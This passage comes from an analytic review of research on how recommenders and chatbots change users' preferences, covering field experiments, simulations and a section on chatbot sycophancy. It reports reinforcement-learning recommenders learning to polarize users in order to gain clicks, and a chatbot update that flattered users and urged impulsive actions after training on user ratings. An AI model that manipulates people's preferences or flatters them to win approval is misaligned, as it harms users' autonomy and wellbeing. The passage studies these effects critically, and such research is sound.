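Their explanation is that the recommender detected demand that already existed. Suppose a user would enjoy celebrity videos but the system's estimate of that interest is too low. The system then rarely shows such videos and gets few reactions to them, so its estimate stays low. The campaign broke this cycle by putting a celebrity in the feed. The user responded well, the system raised its estimate, and the feed stayed different after the boost ended. This explanation treats the user's taste as fixed and only the system's estimate as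 changing, unlike the 2021 model, in which the taste itself changes.

Luo and colleagues test this account against several rivals. The effect lasted for weeks and changed the mix of recommendations across 38 categories, whereas an effect of persuasion, novelty or attention to the app should have faded quickly and stayed close to the reminders. They argue that habit would have reproduced old viewing patterns. They take advertising more seriously, because a celebrity's appearance could make users want celebrity content. To separate the two explanations, they looked at what the system recommended and how often users played it. Recommendations shifted towards categories that had been common in the feeds of celebrity fans before the campaign. Users also played a larger share of recommended videos in almost every category. Advertising for celebrities should have tied this increase to closeness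 to celebrity content, but they found no significant relationship between the two.

In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment in recommendations was only 0.6% higher in relative terms, while games rose by 3.9% and astrology by 3.0%. If the system had discovered a demand for celebrities, one would expect celebrity content to gain the most. Late-night viewers may prefer games, in which case staying up later would change the mix by itself. A habit of staying up late could then explain much of the pattern, and the argument against habit as repeated viewing doesn't address this. Luo and colleagues also point to larger effects among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but those differences are not statistically significant.

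They acknowledge that the reminders may have strengthened users' attachment to the platform in general. But viewing of live streams, which the boosted feed doesn't include, did not change. Late-night use fell slightly among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, possibly because a few took the advice, though the result is only marginally significant.

The result from Luo and colleagues matters for the Facebook trial, although they did not test the demotion of harmful videos. Changing what a system shows also changes the data it learns from, so the effects can outlast the intervention and spread to other content. Three weeks of exposure and interaction counts would miss most of these later and wider effects.

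### Simulations with retrained recommenders

Recent simulations also include many users whose choices retrain a shared recommender, which the 2021 model lacks. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started from the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people and retrained each of several recommenders every month for two simulated years. They varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always. With most recommenders, following the recommendations more often concentrated purchases on fewer products overall. The effect on similarity between users depended on the method. Compared with never following the recommendations, always following them raised the overlap between users' purchases by up to 110% with LightGCN, which learns from the network of users and items, and lowered it by 33% with NeuMF, a neural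 version of matrix factorization.

In a second study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) added listening data from the music service Last.fm. On the Amazon data, similarity between users more than doubled with three of the eight recommenders. On Last.fm, where the catalogue is larger and users overlap less, it rose by at most about 15%. Concentration increased on both datasets, but more and more slowly, as if approaching a limit. Popularity in these simulations therefore seems to settle, unlike the user vector in Lemma 2, although popularity and the user vector are different quantities.

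Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, replaced the users' choice formula with a language model. Each simulated user had a profile based on a real person's Amazon history and picked one of five recommended products in each of 15 rounds, with retraining after every round. Yang and colleagues compared two recommenders that score items, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two that generate a code identifying the item, TIGER and OneRec. The table gives the average overlap between two users' recommendations in the last round, where 0 means no products in common and 1 means identical lists:

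| Recommender | Type | Office products | Toys and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Scores items | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Scores items | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | Generates codes | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | Generates codes | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally make users less alike. That holds for office products, but for toys and games OneRec ended with the highest overlap between users of the four recommenders. Both types of recommender narrowed the range of product categories shown to each user in most cases.

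It is harder to say how much of the narrowing these recommenders cause. Yang and colleagues' users must choose one of the five products even if none appeals to them, so every list produces a positive signal. In the 2026 study by Barlacchi and colleagues, each person's consumption became less evenly spread over time at every level of reliance on the recommender, including zero. When choosing for themselves, the simulated users in that study draw 40% of their options from popular items and 40% from items they have bought or played before, so their choices would narrow without any recommender.

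## Amplification, learning and manipulation in deployed AI

A viewing history that fills up with one kind of video is weak evidence of preference amplification, because at least three processes can produce it. Suppose cooking videos rise from 20 of every 100 videos a viewer sees in January to 60 in June, and the viewer's clicks on them rise from 12 to 48.

- The viewer may have liked cooking videos just as much in January, and the system took months to find out.
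- The viewer's taste may have grown because the feed contained so many cooking videos, although the system only ever tried to predict the next click.
- The system may have gained by changing the taste. If cooking fans click more reliably than other people, a system that maximizes clicks over several months can learn to turn viewers into cooking fans.

The rise in the click rate on cooking videos from 60% to 80% doesn't show whether the viewer's taste changed, because the recommender may have learned which cooking videos this viewer prefers. A better test is to show the viewer randomly picked cooking videos in January and again in June. If the viewer's taste is fixed, the click rate should stay about the same. If it rises, the platform still needs to compare this viewer with similar viewers whose feeds it kept mixed, because people also take up cooking for reasons unrelated to their feed.

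Whether the system gained by the change in a viewer's preferences or merely caused it depends on how the system came to make its recommendations. Observing the viewer cannot settle this, because the viewer may have the same experience either way. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) proposed asking what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the system would have made the same recommendations in the same situations, the change was a side effect.

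The 2021 recommender amplifies preferences purely as a side effect. Its updates fit only the latest feedback and involve no planning, but the user vector still grows. Kalimeris and colleagues point out that their rule takes the gradient separately for each item and then averages over the items. The update therefore treats the selection probabilities as fixed, even though they depend on the user vector that it is changing.

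The system's predictions do improve as a result, because a user with strong tastes is easier to predict. In the one-item example with γ = 0.5, the average loss (the measure of error that the updates reduce) falls from about 0.64 to about 0.30 after 200 rounds. The update rule does not make use of the fact that stronger tastes are easier to predict, but another training method might.

### Does short-sighted training remove the problem?

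In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a learner starts to exploit its influence on its own data. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, and "hidden" if the system learns as though the incentive did not exist. They are concerned that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the objective stays the same.

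In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner plays a game against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A learner that counts only the current reward should defect, and simple learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of the learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better and were kept, so the population often ended up cooperating.

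Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards by trial and error, sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs it cooperated about 80–90% of the time, even though future rewards were given zero weight. Because it usually repeated its previous action, it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated before.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article always increased interest in its topic, and how often users came back depended on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The change in interests was built into the simulation, so the simulation can only show that the training method affects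 how large the change is. As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners among separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit later from changes it had caused. This worked well in the game but not for the news recommender.

Real platforms also have an outer loop of selection, since they repeatedly retrain and tune their models. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest that this process might favour long-term manipulative strategies that raise profits, even if each model only optimizes a short-term measure. Several platforms also seemed to be considering reinforcement learning to optimize long-term measures, originally in part to reduce clickbait.

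Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated what reinforcement learning could do with that longer horizon. Their system shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward for each click. Their "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each right-wing post raises this user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

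The system learned to use roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's leaning, then show mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter and left-wing ones in the second half. This strategy can increase total clicks. Showing eight right-wing posts in place of left-wing ones loses 2.4 expected clicks, but if this raises the left-wing click rate from 40% to 75%, the last 15 posts bring in 5.25 more. For a centrist user, whom it couldn't polarize, the system followed the initial preferences.

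A much simpler rule earned similar rewards. It recommends the first ten posts at random, then stays with the source that has done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that a system can do well without tampering, though they acknowledge that the random posts also polarize users a little. Their test for tampering also seems too broad, because it would classify Dean and Morgenstern's recommender as tampering, even though that recommender uses its influence to keep preferences from changing.

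Short-sighted training can thus remove the incentive to plan a change in the user, provided that no outer loop selects for long-term results, but the system may still change the user as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues note that having no incentive to change preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them.

### Measuring and penalizing changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to address changes in users' preferences, whether or not the system plans them. They trained a model on past recommendations and choices to predict how preferences develop. A platform can then simulate a new recommender's effect on preferences before any real user sees its recommendations.

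They evaluate the items users choose by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had if recommendations had been random. A system that gets clicks by changing users' preferences will do well on the first measure and badly on the other two. The penalized systems maximize all three measures, weighted equally.

In their simulation, a preference is a direction on a circle. Users start near 130 degrees and choose more predictably around 80 and 270 degrees, so the system can gain by moving them there. The table gives the results when the system trains on the simulated users directly:

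| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-term system got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had no value under their initial preferences. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but less far. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe the engagement lost through the penalty as slight, but the long-term system lost about 30%, which a platform is unlikely to consider slight.

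A real platform would have to rely on estimated preferences. The learned user model estimated a total score of 7.17 for an unpenalized long-term system trained on it, more than twice the system's true score of 3.36. The model still ranked both penalized long-term systems above both unpenalized ones. The method also depends on an assumption about how preferences turn into choices, and the simulated users are simpler than real people.

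Choosing a baseline for acceptable change is harder. Using initial preferences as the baseline penalizes any change that comes from learning. Random recommendations are meant to approximate life without a recommender, but the user vector in the 2021 model grows under them too, so this baseline would treat some amplification as natural. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender should mean random posts, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. They also ask what to do if people would have become more polarized without the system.

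One alternative is to ask users which preferences they would like to have. A platform could ask how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later whether they approve of how their tastes have changed. This seems better than having engineers decide which preferences are natural. But a change in users' tastes may itself lead them to approve of the change, and a platform that earns money from attention has a reason to ignore users who want to spend less time on it.

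### Whether unplanned change is manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They count a system as having intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, even if it is not conscious. The 2021 recommender has no intent in this sense, but the system in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation arguably does.

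The case for requiring intent is that "manipulation" would otherwise cover accidents. A system that tries random actions may once do something covert and harmful that happens to raise its reward, and it seems odd to call that manipulation. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) likewise use intent to separate incidental from purposeful manipulation, because they read the law as prohibiting techniques that somebody uses purposefully.

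The case against requiring intent for manipulation is that there is no agreed way to measure intent in a machine, and the person affected may be no better off without it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intention from the designers, the product or the foreseeable effect, similar to the use of foreseeable harm in negligence law. On that view, a company whose researchers have described how feeds amplify preferences could not easily claim that the effect was unforeseeable.

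Influence can be intended without being manipulative. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. Such a system is useless unless it changes what students believe. It makes more sense to reserve "manipulation" for systems that exploit their influence, and to also hold companies responsible for foreseeable side effects.

Demotion raises a similar question about the platform. In the Facebook trial, the company selected users by what they had seen, not by whether they had asked to see less of it. One defence is that every ranking favours some tastes over others, and that leaving an amplified taste alone is also a choice. Platforms have demoted clickbait and angry posts for similar reasons.

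The objection to the demotion is that the company used a classifier and its own judgment to decide that a taste for permitted videos was a problem. The demotion was also intentional, unlike the amplification it was meant to correct, and it was covert if users did not know about it. It would be easier to justify if users could see it and switch it off.

### Evidence from political feeds

The work on incentives relies on simulations in which researchers decide how users change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured change in real people. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

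Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the algorithm increased engagement and moved some opinions in a conservative direction. It made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. An index of all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations, a small but statistically clear effect. Partisanship and hostility between the parties' supporters did not change significantly.

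Turning the algorithm off did not reverse the shift in opinions. The estimated effect on the same index was 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction, precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the original effect.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this asymmetry to the accounts that users follow. People who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. After the switch, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of users who had stayed on the chronological setting. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had already chosen.

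In the sleep-reminder experiment, the lasting change was probably in the system's estimate of the user. On X, part of the change is in the list of accounts the user chooses to follow, so the user would still see the same activists if the platform reset its estimates. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may differ from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

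The X result also doesn't fit the 2021 model well. A recommender that amplified existing tastes should have made Democrats' feeds more liberal, but the conservative share of political posts shown to Democrats was higher in the algorithmic feed (9.3%) than in the chronological one (5.4%). The algorithm did favour activists from each user's own side, which looks more like amplification. The opinion changes occurred mainly among Republicans and Independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

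During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. Gauthier and colleagues recount that this changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. The lack of a detectable political effect matches the result of turning off the algorithm on X. The X experiment shows that an algorithm can have already influenced users even if turning it off has no detectable effect, but it doesn't show that Meta's algorithms had done so.

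Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) study a related puzzle about YouTube in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly extreme videos, but browsing records suggest that real people mostly find such videos in other ways, such as through links on other websites.

Their model has 600 users, 600 items and five political topics, and recommends what similar users have consumed. When simulated users who had started with one far-right item chose at random, far-right items rose from about 13% to 17% of recommendations over 20 steps. When users chose according to their own preferences, they consumed extreme items no more often than if they had picked from the whole catalogue, and on average less often. A recommender can therefore favour extreme content without increasing how much of it people consume, because most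 users ignore it.

This is a good reason to distrust audits by automated accounts that click on everything. But Horta Ribeiro and colleagues keep users' preferences fixed, so their model cannot show whether recommendations change those preferences. They suggest that models in which the recommender shapes preferences could help answer that question.

### Chatbots and user approval

Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval of the answers, which rewards any behaviour that wins approval, including flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

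Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. The company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that good results in trials with users persuaded OpenAI to release it. The episode shows that a model can learn to please people in ways its developer did not intend, but it doesn't show that the users changed.

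In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) measured changes in users over three weeks. The 1,364 participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The sycophantic group's preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), but spent no less time with other people.

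Participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbots, especially the sycophantic one. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so this growth must have come from the participants rather than from the system adapting to them. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people preferred the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three. A company that trained its model on such choices would push it towards the behaviour that had these effects.

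*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, suggests that flattery may not be necessary. The researchers asked participants whether they wanted to talk about an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then assigned the partner at random. Five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a person. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 participants talked to a chatbot every day, and their preferences shifted from people towards AI only when the conversations turned personal.

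Fang and colleagues had earlier analysed what appears to be the same four-week trial. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that they found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on users, but that heavier voluntary use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more. Because they assigned participants at random, the five-minute experiments give stronger evidence that contact with AI changes preferences, though only over a very short time.

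Like the 2021 model, OpenAI's system learns from immediate reactions to its own output, and those reactions can change with exposure even if nobody plans it. But the 2021 recommender updates a separate vector for each user and picks from a fixed catalogue, while OpenAI's update changed one model for everyone, and that model writes its own answers. The change measured in chatbot users was a greater inclination to turn to the chatbot itself, whereas Kalimeris and colleagues describe a growing taste for certain items.
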